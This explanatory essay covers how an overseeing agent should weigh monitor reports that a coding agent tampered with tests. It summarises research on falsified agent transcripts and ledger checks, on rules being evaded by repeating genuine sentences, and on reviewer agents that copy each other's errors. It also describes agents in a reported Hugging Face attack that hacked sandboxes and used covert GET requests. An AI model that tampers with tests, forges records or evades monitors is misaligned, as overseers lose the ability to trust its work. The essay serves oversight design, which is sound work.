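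To see whether readers would notice a changed record, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each. They deleted an entry, rewrote one (turning a failed test into a passing one, for example) or added an event that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one better than chance. Three models and a panel of people then judged each version separately.

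| Reader | Altered records missed | Altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 63% | 37% | 10% |

Gemini missed the fewest alterations, but only because it treated two in five genuine records as suspect. Claude was the best at distinguishing altered records from genuine ones, but it missed half of the alterations and did not spot large ones more easily than small ones.

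Claude had particular trouble noticing deleted replies. When Dai and colleagues asked it directly whether a record was faithful, it called 7 of 14 records with a deleted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. It flagged all 14 records with an invented sentence as unfaithful. Yet when they asked only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the invented sentence every time as the agent's report. B faces this second kind of question, because the company asks it what A did, not whether A's transcript is genuine.

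The three reader models were still good at their usual job of naming the fault that a run had addressed. With the record, they were right in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and say whether those passages contained more than the agent's own words. Claude overstated the share that did by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages were not in the material. D should therefore open message 212 rather than just note that B cited it.

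### A second writer

Dai and colleagues address this with a second account of the run, which they call a ledger. A separate program records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Another program then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness left out any entry that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any that appears only in its own record.

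This comparison caught 109 of 115 altered records that the checking rules had not been written for. The false alarms are harder to judge because a harness legitimately adds some text of its own, which the rules need to exempt. With exemptions set in advance, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After Dai and colleagues read the records and added exemptions, it flagged one. They then froze all the rules and ran a new test with another company's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented or changed entries in 84 unaltered records. It found missing entries in 15 of those 84, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.

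Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would get past them. It succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change stopped this, but the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

The ledger has to cover the agent's actions as well as its messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the message record, so both received the same false result. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

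This is the strongest evidence here that keeping a different record helps more than reading more carefully, though it comes from five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. Whoever controls the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger.

In the refund pipeline, a ledger would show that A's run changed the test file, whatever A, B or C wrote about it. The ledger wouldn't show whether the task allowed the change. A program would need to read the ledger, because the models named faults no more accurately when given the ledger as well as the record.

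### When the evidence is missing

A checked record can still be incomplete, so D needs a rule for that case. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proposes fixing four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The claim is then supported, contradicted or undecidable. If a required record is missing and nothing else settles the claim, it is undecidable, not false.

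Zhao illustrates this with a fictional firm that requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The mail system shows one such email, and the complete approval log contains no approval for it, which contradicts the claim that the agent followed the policy. For another email, the approval log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. An approval may have existed, so the claim is undecidable for this email. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failing.

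As with the lieutenant and the two identical sets of messages, if the same records could exist whether the claim is true or false, no rule based only on those records can always be right. For the same reason, valid signatures don't show that a log is complete. An agent can leave out a forbidden action and sign everything else, and the signatures will be as valid as if the action had never happened.

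A general claim is much easier to contradict than to support. If the company claims that A altered no tests in September, one authenticated test edit by A that month contradicts it. To support the claim, the company needs a record of every change to the test files that month, from software that A can't bypass. B's charge about message 212 is easier to support because it concerns a single edit. But if the tool's response is missing and no other record of the file survives, D should treat the charge as undecidable rather than blame or clear A.

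One objection is that this rewards losing records, since an operator can turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one by deleting an incriminating log. PCM is stricter with senders, since a claim fails if the attached records contain no matching event. That is reasonable if the sender chose which records to attach, but it would be unfair to A if the company's own storage had failed. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty, but an undecidable claim need not have the same consequences as a supported one. The company could refuse to release code whose test history is undecidable without concluding that A did anything wrong.

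### A provenance test

Zhao has not tested the rule, but suggests planting known violations in complete records and then deleting parts of the evidence. The refund company could combine this with Dai and colleagues' method. It would take 200 tasks for which it has both A's transcript and a ledger, and divide them into five groups of 40:

| Change to the record | Example | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
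| Delete an entry | Remove the tool's response at message 212 | Report a missing entry; call the charge undecidable if nothing else settles it |
| Alter an entry | Turn a failed test into a pass | Report a changed entry |
| Invent an entry | Add a message in which a person approves the edit | Report an entry with no counterpart in the ledger |
| Cite the wrong entry | Point B's report to message 112 | Report that the entry is real but does not support the charge |
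| None | Leave everything as it was | Raise no alarm |

The company would sign the shortened and altered records again so that a signature check alone couldn't reveal the changes. It would fix the checking rules beforehand. It would show each checker only one version of a record at a time, because a real auditor has no original to compare it with. It would then calculate a detection rate for each kind of change and a false-positive rate for the untouched records. Running the test with and without the ledger would show how much the ledger adds. With 40 records in a group, a detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

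This measures how well the checks handle damage the company designed. The company can find out what state its real records are in by sampling claims and tracing each one back to the action that produced it.

In their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and told an analysis agent to search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it identified the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript had been cut short or had lost some activity. It could not trace the last message.

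From this, the investigators concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because with 99 of 100 messages traced to an agent, the true share could be from about 95% to nearly 100%. The analysis agent may also have matched some messages wrongly. Some of the transcripts contained falsified entries, so even a successful trace shows only what the transcript records.

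The same method had already shown that the investigators' first batch of about 285 transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the batch held roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and then supplied a much larger set. Even if every transcript in the first batch was genuine, investigators relying on that batch alone would have missed most of the agents' activity.

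The refund company can trace reports more easily because B cites a message number and makes only about 88 reports a month. The company could trace all of them and sort them into four groups: reports whose action exists and supports them, reports whose action exists but doesn't support them, reports it can trace only to an agent, and reports it can't trace at all. The second group would point to errors by B or C, and the last two would point to faults in the records. The company would still need to calculate separately how much to rely on B.

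Tracing reports back to actions can't reveal actions that nobody reported. To find those, the company has to draw a sample of changed test files from the ledger and look for B's report on each. If B detects 80% of tampering, about one in five of the tampered tests in the sample will have no report.

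## How much weight a reporter, or several reporters, deserve

D often has to act before anyone has traced a claim to its source. If nobody has opened message 212, D has only B's claim that A altered the test, so how much D trusts B should affect what D concludes about A.

### Discounting a report

*A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (Jøsang, 2001) introduced subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that may rest on little evidence. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Someone with no evidence has the opinion (0, 0, 1), while someone with plenty of evidence pointing both ways might have (0.5, 0.5, 0). Both might give a probability of 50%, but the first would change their mind much more easily.

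Let D's trust in B be (b₁, d₁, u₁), and let B's opinion that A tampered with the test be (b₂, d₂, u₂). The discounting rule gives D this opinion about A:

belief = b₁ × b₂

disbelief = b₁ × d₂

uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

Suppose D's trust in B is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and B's opinion is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). D's belief is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, its disbelief is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

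D's distrust of B counts entirely as uncertainty, because an unreliable reporter's claims are not reliably false. If B writes its reports without reading the transcripts, its accusation is not evidence either way about whether A tampered. Complete distrust of B therefore gives (0, 0, 1), as if B had never reported. A rule that turned distrust into the opposite belief would give (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and D would think A is innocent because B accused it. That would make sense only if D knew that B reverses its findings.

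If D needs a single probability, *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* gives it as belief plus uncertainty times the base rate. With the refund company's base rate of 5%, that is 0.56 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 57.4%.

D's trust in B's charges has to reflect how often those charges are right, not how often B's verdicts are right overall. In the earlier example where 1% of runs are bad, the reviewer gives the right verdict on about 95% of all runs, mostly by clearing good ones, but only 13.9% of its charges are right. If D set its trust in B's charges at 0.95, the figure would be far too high. The likelihood ratio avoids this mistake by treating false charges and missed bad runs separately, so it is the better tool once the company has measured B's rates. Subjective logic is more useful before then, because it shows how much of D's opinion has no evidence behind it. There are also alternatives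 to Jøsang's rule. *Subjective logic operators in trust assessment*, by Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, sets out requirements for discounting and proposes other rules that meet them.

### Grading a chain by its weakest link

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) takes a simpler rule from the study of hadith, the statements attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars recorded each hadith's isnād, the chain of people who had transmitted it, graded every transmitter, and judged the chain only as reliable as its weakest member.

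In Raja's version, the transmitters are sources, programs and models, and each is rated reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. A chain with a missing step is weak at best. A separate check looks for conflicts between the claim and what the system already holds. The two results determine whether the system serves the claim, sends it to a person or quarantines it.

The two rules give very different results for long chains. If an opinion with a belief of 0.7 passes through four agents, each trusted at 0.8, Jøsang's rule reduces the belief to 0.29. The weakest-link rule grades a chain of four acceptable agents as acceptable, the same grade it gives a single acceptable agent. That is too generous because errors build up. Four relays, each with a 5% error rate, cut the likelihood ratio of B's reports from 16 to 3.4. But the weakest-link rule needs no numbers, and it identifies the agent that lowered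 the grade. Raja prefers grades partly because people put too much confidence in decimals that have no data behind them.

To test the framework, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and simulated four transmitters that damaged claims at rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%, for example by swapping digits or dropping negations. The framework graded the transmitters by auditing claims from one part of the collection, then applied the grades to the other 14,001 claims. It correctly rejected the transmitter with the 15% rate and quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected transmitter.

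It missed the worst one, an old text-extraction program with the 18% rate, which never received a grade. Raja says the program appeared too rarely in the audited part to be graded in any subject. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which names only two extraction programs and describes assigning them to claims uniformly at random, so the old program should have handled about half the claims. Whatever the cause, the company should treat an agent with no grade as a risk rather than as an agent with a clean record.

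The framework served no damaged claims, but in the main comparison it served at most 4.8% of all claims. The content check was inconclusive for most claims, so the framework held them for review. In a separate set of runs, a more lenient grading policy raised the share served to 10%, but the framework then recovered none of the four transmitters' grades. A system can easily avoid errors by serving almost nothing, and Raja doesn't claim that this one beats simpler methods. At the refund company, the equivalent would be D holding nearly every task for a person.

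### Learning who is reliable from past answers

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, have the receiving model judge its peers from their earlier answers. They first showed that models tend to ignore this history. They trained small models on questions where one peer had always been right and another always wrong, with the history and the new answers in the same prompt. At test time, they made the reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right. When the peers also gave their reasoning, the swap changed accuracy by at most 5.4 percentage points, so the models had mostly been judging the reasoning given with the new answers.

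Epistemic Context Learning has two stages. In the first, the model gets only five earlier questions with each peer's answers, and writes a profile of how reliable each peer is. In the second, it gets the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the earlier questions and answers. The profile is already written by then, so a persuasive new answer can't affect it. Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller models with a reward for naming the most reliable peer.

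The gains were more consistent when three of four peers gave answers with deliberately planted errors and the fourth was always right. On hard science questions, the small model Qwen 3-4B scored 67.5% with profiles, compared with 47.5% when it saw only the current answers. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90% to 100%. There were only 40 test questions, so these gains amount to eight more correct answers for Qwen and four more for Gemini. When the peers were ordinary models without planted errors, Qwen rose from 42.5% to 70% on the same questions, but Gemini fell from 90% to 85%.

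This would be harder for D. The sample history that Zhou and colleagues print contains the peers' answers but not the correct ones, so the model has to work out which peers were right. A capable model can often do that with exam questions, but D can't do it with B's old reports unless it has the transcripts. A useful profile of B would have to include the results of human checks on the tasks B reported and on some of the tasks it cleared, because checking only the reported tasks wouldn't reveal what B misses.

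### When a record does not carry over

B's track record may come from a different kind of claim or an earlier version of its model. METR's monitors were better at catching reward hacking than sandbagging, so a record based on reward hacking would overstate their ability to catch sandbagging. A model update could suddenly change both abilities.

A receiver that uses records well is more exposed to this problem than one that ignores them. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with reliability profiles in place, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. They warn that a receiver may rely too heavily on a peer that later fails or comes under someone else's control. An agent could also build a good record on easy claims and then mislead D about one that matters.

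Raja proposes grading each transmitter separately for each subject and erasing its grades when its model changes. This is sensible, but it leaves few reports to base each grade on. B makes about 88 reports a month. If the company's work fell evenly into five kinds and B's model changed every two months, the company would have about 35 reports of each kind per version. Even if people checked every one, the estimated share of correct reports would have a margin of error of 16 or 17 percentage points either way. Providers can change a hosted model without changing its name, as Raja notes, so the company should also retest B on a schedule.

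A compromise is to keep the old record but give it less weight. After an update, D could halve its belief and disbelief in B and move the rest into uncertainty, so that (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). The report from the earlier example would then leave D with (0.28, 0.08, 0.64). D would still lean towards believing that A tampered, but it would have much more reason to look at the transcript.

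### What a second report adds

The company could also ask a second reviewer. In the earlier case, 1% of runs are bad and one report multiplies the odds that a run is bad by 16, to 16:99, a probability of 13.9%. If a second reviewer with the same rates also reports the run, and its errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the odds rise by another factor of 16 to 256:99, a probability of 256 / 355, or 72.1%.

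If the second report copies the first, it would have appeared whether or not the run was bad. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the run was bad stays at 13.9%.

Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest. This table gives the probability that a run is bad when both report it as bad.

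| Share of verdicts that the second reviewer copies | 1% of runs are bad | 5% of runs are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.1% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 47.8% | 82.6% |
| 25% | 32.3% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 21.7% | 59.1% |
| All | 13.9% | 45.7% |

Even occasional copying makes a second report much less informative. At a base rate of 1%, copying one verdict in ten removes more than 40% of what the second report would have added, because independent reviewers seldom accuse the same innocent agent, whereas copying a false alarm always produces agreement.

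C's summary can easily obscure whether the reviewers checked A's work independently. If C writes "two reviewers found that A altered a test", D can't tell whether the second reviewer read A's transcript or only B's report.

### Where hidden dependence comes from

Two reviewers who never see each other's work can still make the same errors, most obviously because they read the same transcript. Suppose that in 1% of innocent runs, the record would lead any reader to report tampering, perhaps because the instruction that allowed the edit is missing. If these cases are part of each reviewer's 5% false-positive rate, two matching reports raise the probability of tampering from 1% to about 36%, instead of 72%. However many reviewers agree, the probability can't rise above 45%, because a faulty record would mislead them all. To do better, the company needs a different source, such as a separate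 log of file changes.

Reviewers with the same base model may also share blind spots. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini models gained little from a reliable peer when that peer was Gemini 3 Flash, and suggest that its knowledge largely overlapped with theirs. Reviewers that share a prompt can also make the same mistake, even if they use different models. If the prompt tells every reviewer to report any edit to a test file, they will all accuse an agent that was asked to update the tests.

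Hadith scholars used the word madār for a transmitter through whom several apparently separate chains pass. Raja's framework looks for the equivalent by checking whether two chains share a transmitter, a model family or an original source. If they do, it doesn't count them as corroborating each other. Raja acknowledges that chains with none of these in common can still repeat the same mistake.

The company can also check the verdicts for signs that the reviewers' errors are related. If B and a second reviewer both catch 80% of tampering with a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are unrelated, they should disagree on about 106 of the 1,000 tasks each month. Both should report about 34 tasks, including two or three where the agent is innocent. If they disagree on just 30 tasks, or people find 20 innocent agents among the joint reports, the second reviewer is adding much less than it seems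 to.

### Voting before reading other reports

Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested what happens when reviewers read each other's work. POIROT is a procedure in which the agents that carried out a failed task work out which of them, or which other part of the system, caused the failure. Each agent first reviews the session alone and writes a report on its own behaviour and the others'. It then votes privately and may accuse several parties or none. A program adds up the votes.

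The experiment used three models and three sets of failures: 121 cases from the Who&When benchmark, 150 runs of a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic, and 102 runs of a trading system with twelve agents. The faults in the clinic and the trading system were planted. Within each run, all the agents used the same base model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues changed what the agents saw before voting, and compared the results with a single outside model that read the whole log. The differences were clearest in the trading system:

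| Who decided, and on what basis | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One outside model | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| Agents, from the log | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| Agents, after writing their own reports | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Agents, after reading everyone's reports | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| Agents, after also questioning each other | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Two of the models scored 49 percentage points lower when agents read everyone's reports before voting. The trading data contained a harmless oddity, a feed that gave financial results from the future, and most agents mentioned it in their reports. Agents that voted without seeing the other reports usually named the party whose behaviour they thought most serious, which was normally the right one. After reading that many others had flagged the analyst who used the feed, agents often added that analyst to their votes.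 With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes kept the real culprit and added an innocent party. Together, these votes gave the analyst at least as much support as the culprit.

Questioning each other made the agents less unanimous but didn't restore their original judgment. In the clinic, it lowered accuracy by a further 13 to 16 points. On the trading runs, the full procedure used 78 to 111 times as many tokens as the outside model.

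Sharing reports did not always reduce accuracy. In the clinic and on Who&When, which had no equivalent of the odd data feed, accuracy changed by between −5.3 and +2.5 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But the share of unanimous votes rose in all nine combinations of model and failure set, from 0–39% to 30–79%. Unanimity among agents that have read each other's reports is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

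Private votes after an agent's own report beat the outside model in all nine combinations, significantly in eight. This lead may be somewhat inflated because the program that counted the votes used the true number of culprits in each case. Every way of voting had that advantage, so it doesn't explain the losses from sharing. The result also shows that agents with the same base model can still add to one another's evidence. However, these agents had different roles and saw different parts of the session, whereas two copies of B with the same prompt and transcript would not.

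### Adopting a peer's false premise

Agents can mislead each other without intending to. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents debate questions after some of the agents had read a false passage supporting a wrong answer. For comparison, they had the same model answer three times separately, with the false passage supplied in the same number of runs, and took the majority answer.

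With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate answers. On ethics questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the agents voted. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often and because of when it spoke, not because it was more persuasive than other agents who disagreed with a peer. Others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. A similar effect could give C's line too much weight if it is the last thing D reads.

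Debate did help when most of the agents had read the false passage, by up to 24 points with voting. Becker and colleagues used questions that the models could often answer from their own knowledge, so the agents had some way to correct one another. D has no such knowledge of what happened at message 212, and POIROT's agents likewise had no correct answer to check their suspicions against.

A reviewer may also check a conclusion without checking the premise behind it. Becker and colleagues describe a test by Trivedi in which models reviewed an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops recording when a file was last opened. Most of the models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the relevant knowledge to object. In the refund pipeline, B might write that A changed a test "although the task forbade it".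 A second reviewer could open message 212, find the edit and confirm the report without reading the task. D would then have two reports of the edit but only one source for the claim that the task forbade it.

Becker and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a one-sentence warning to agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The second was an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. This never improved accuracy, probably because the other agents had already given their answers. The refund company could add such a warning to D's prompt at almost no cost. It should also give the second reviewer the task and the transcript but withhold B's report until that reviewer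 has recorded a verdict, so that the reviewer doesn't inherit B's premise.

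## What a flag may be used for

Even after D discounts B's report and gets a second opinion, the resulting probability is often well short of proof. Whether it is high enough depends on how D will use it. The refund company lets D use B's reports only as flags, and courts have long had similar rules about evidence.

### Evidence for one purpose

Under Rule 801(c) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is hearsay if the speaker made it outside the current trial or hearing and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions. Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor, and a witness heard someone tell the manager an hour earlier that there was water in the aisle. The remark is hearsay if the shopper's lawyer offers it to prove that the floor was wet, but not if the lawyer offers it to prove that the manager had been warned,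 because it was a warning whether or not it was correct.

Rule 105 covers evidence that is admissible for one purpose but not for another. If a party asks in time, the judge must restrict the evidence to its proper purpose and instruct the jury accordingly. The jury could then use the remark to decide what the manager knew, but not whether the floor was wet. A limited purpose in a pipeline works the same way. The company states what a report is for and bars every other use.

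B's report could serve a purpose like the lawyer's second one. If the company later asks whether D ignored a warning when it accepted A's code, the report matters even if B was wrong about A. But when the report is used as a flag, a person opens message 212 only because B might be right. If B accused agents at random, its reports would give no reason to open one transcript rather than another. Rule 801(c) is therefore a poor model for a flag, which depends on its claim possibly being true.

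A tip to the police is a better analogy for a flag. Most US evidence rules don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue a search warrant, so hearsay can justify a search even if it couldn't prove the crime at trial. But a tip needs some support. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful, because the caller's accurate description of the man didn't show that the caller knew about the gun.

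Both parts of that ruling apply to the refund case. B may cite message 212 correctly, and the edit may be there, but that doesn't show that the task forbade the edit. And just as finding the gun didn't make the search lawful, misusing B's report is still misuse even if the task did forbid the edit.

### Five uses, in order

The company could use B's reports in five ways, listed here from the least to the most serious for A:

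| Use | What it requires | Cost of one false report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count cases | Known error rates for B; single reports can be wrong | Almost none |
| Order a review queue | B reports bad runs more often than innocent ones | Someone reads a less urgent case first |
| Open a review | A small chance that the report is right | One wasted review |
| Restrict the subject | A chance that grows with the harm of the restriction | Delayed or lost work |
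| Sanction the subject | A finding from the record itself | A lasting penalty for something that didn't happen |

Restricting A might mean holding back its code or taking it off refund work for a day. A sanction might mean replacing A permanently or training its model against the reported behaviour. Training on false reports would be especially harmful because the model would learn to avoid harmless behaviour.

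B's reports don't need to be very accurate to help decide which tasks to review first. If the company can do only 50 reviews a month and picks tasks at random, it will find two or three tampered tests. If it picks 50 of the roughly 88 tasks that B reports, it will find about 23, or nine times as many, even though more than half of B's reports are wrong.

The purpose of a flag is to get someone to open the transcript. Any decision about A should then rest on what the reviewer finds there. If the reviewer finds nothing, B's report shouldn't count as additional evidence.

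### When a review pays, and when stopping an agent does

Let p be the probability that a task contains a tampered test, and let one review cost 1 unit. Suppose a case that nobody catches costs as much as 50 reviews. If a review always reveals the tampering, it saves 50p on average, so it pays when

50p > 1, or p > 2%.

Stopping an agent is riskier. Suppose that stopping an innocent agent costs 200, and that D has to choose between stopping A and doing nothing. Stopping costs 200(1 − p) on average and doing nothing costs 50p, so stopping pays when

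50p > 200(1 − p), or p > 80%.

| Evidence about a task | Chance that it is bad | Does a review pay? | Does stopping pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1% of runs are bad** | | | |
| One report, after four error-prone relays | 3.3% | Yes | No |
| One report, received directly | 13.9% | Yes | No |
| Two independent reports | 72.1% | Yes | No |
| **5% of runs are bad, as at the refund company** | | | |
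| No report | 1.1% | No | No |
| One report | 45.7% | Yes | No |
| Two independent reports | 93.1% | Yes | Yes |

A report that is wrong 29 times out of 30 can therefore still justify a review, but only narrowly. If missing a case were only 25 times as bad as doing a review, the threshold would be 4%, and a report with a 3.3% chance of being right wouldn't justify one.

The 80% threshold in the last row assumes that D can't have the case reviewed first. If it can, stopping A immediately avoids only the review's loss of 1 and risks an average loss of 200(1 − p), so it is better only when p is above 99.5%. Between 2% and 99.5%, the best choice is to open the transcript, and even two independent reports don't change that.

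But code can do damage while it waits for review. Suppose half of the harm, equivalent to 25 reviews, would happen before a reviewer reaches the case, and holding back innocent code until then does harm equivalent to 2 reviews. A temporary hold is worthwhile when 25p > 2(1 − p), or p > 7.4%. A direct report in the 1% setting meets this threshold, but the one that came through four relays doesn't. Restrictions that do little harm and are easy to reverse can therefore be justified by much weaker evidence than removal from the job.

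With these costs, the refund company saves by reviewing only the tasks that B flags. This costs about 588 units a month, made up of 88 for the reviews and 500 for the ten cases B misses. Reviewing all 1,000 tasks would cost 1,000 units, and reviewing none would cost 2,500 because all 50 cases would be missed.

All these figures depend on how common tampering is, which the company doesn't know. B's reports can help with that too.

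### Counting cases with unreliable reports

Let π be the true share of bad runs, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of runs that B flags, r, includes true and false reports:

r = πd + (1 − π)f.

Solving for π gives

π = (r − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, similar to METR's, a flag rate of 5.75% gives an estimated true rate of (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. Taking the flags at face value would give a figure almost six times as high.

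The correction works even though 86% of those flags are false, because it needs only B's error rates and the total. It can't identify which flagged runs are bad.

When the behaviour is rare, small errors in f change the estimate a lot. If B's false-positive rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same flag rate would give an estimate of (5.75 − 4.5) / (80 − 4.5), or 1.7%. If it were 5.75%, the estimate would be zero. A company that measured a 5% rate on METR's 1,014 reviewed innocent runs would know it only to within about 1.3 percentage points. The true share of bad runs could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.7%. Narrowing the margin on f to a tenth of a point would take roughly 180,000 innocent runs.

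The refund company can estimate its tampering rate more reliably because tampering there is more common. B flags 8.75% of tasks, which implies a tampering rate of 5% if f is 5% and 5.6% if f is 4.5%. With only one month of data, chance alone still leaves a margin of error of more than two percentage points, so the company should pool several months. Human checks on random samples of reported and cleared tasks would also show whether B's error rates have changed since the test.

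### A second check on each flag

A company can also have a second model check the first one's flags. Researchers did this when they looked for misconduct in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Claude Opus 5 read each session and judged whether the agent had oversold its work or weakened a check on it, and whether the case was severe. For every case marked severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent, weighed this against the first judgment, and decided whether to overturn that judgment. The researchers read the disagreements and revised their instructions.

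Severe cases of each behaviour appeared in just under 2% of the public sessions examined. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often another company would find severe cases.

The second model saw the first one's verdict, so its own verdict isn't independent, but it can still be good at removing false alarms. Suppose the second model at the refund company keeps 90% of B's true reports and 20% of the false ones. B makes 40 true and 47 or 48 false reports a month, so 36 true and nine or ten false reports remain, and the share of reports that are true rises from 45.7% to 79%.

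If a person reviews only the flags that survive the sceptic, the company saves about 42 reviews a month but misses four more cases, at a cost of 200. It would do better to send every flag to a person and use the sceptic's opinion to decide which to review first. The sceptic is more useful when a false report is expensive, such as when it could hold back an important release.

How a judge should treat doubt also depends on how its flags will be used. In the coding-agent study, the judge had to treat a case as not severe if the transcript left the matter unknown. That rule is sensible for a published count of serious misconduct but would be bad for a review queue, because unclear cases are often where a person reading the transcript can add the most.

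### Hotlines for agents

B reports on A because the company gave it that job. An agent can also come across misconduct while doing something else and may have nobody to tell. Two hotlines for such agents drew press attention in September 2026, and Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) linked them to a series of recent incidents.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents with little internet access. A sandboxed agent can often still send a GET request, the basic command for fetching a web page. *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*, an article from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3, explains that the agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests and can hold a conversation this way. The second service, AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access. They send a report with a single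 command and may mark it as public.

*KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, says developers can copy ready-made instructions from the second site into their agents' prompts. These instructions ask an agent to report credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misuse of login details. The threshold is low, as it should be for a flag. Heute counted three reports from agents so far, two about the Hugging Face incident and one about an incident that was not yet public. That is far too few to estimate how often such reports are right.

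Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* reports that both hotlines accept messages from people, but Greenblatt asks in his web forum profile that only AIs use his. The operators cannot easily tell who is writing, so a report may come from a person posing as an agent or from one agent posing as another.

If a sandbox allows requests to any web address so that an agent can send a hotline a message hidden in the address, the agent can send out anything else the same way. Cadena 3 notes that rogue agents had used GET requests similarly to write messages on a German wiki. A company could reduce this risk by allowing requests only to the hotline's address, or by running its own hotline inside the sandbox.

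### Why silence does not clear an agent

Agents won't necessarily use a channel just because it exists. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity. The search returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Six hits would be about 2% of the transcripts if the search covered only the first batch of about 285, and less than half a percent if it covered the full set of about 1,300.

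In two news reports, these figures have already lost the lower half of the investigators' range. Cadena 3 quotes a commentator, George Ingebretsen, who put the number at about five or six out of "thousands" of agents. Diario Popular also gives five or six.

An analysis agent gave Wijk and colleagues three main reasons for the agents' silence. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task. Some saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for another way. Others used the agents' shared message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in a log. The analysis agent is itself a model interpreting a handful of transcripts, but none of the main reasons it gave was that the agents had seen nothing wrong.

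Agents sometimes restrained one another. One agent asked the board for consent to email a private dataset's owner from a sandbox the group had hacked. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. Both could recognise misconduct, but nobody told the people responsible for them about it.

An agent's silence is evidence against tampering only to the extent that the agent would have reported tampering. B reports most tampering, so its silence lowers the chance of tampering from 5% to 1.1%. If a bystander agent would report only one case of tampering in 200, and would never raise a false alarm, its silence lowers the chance only to 4.98%. D should therefore never record "no agent complained" as a reason to accept A's code.

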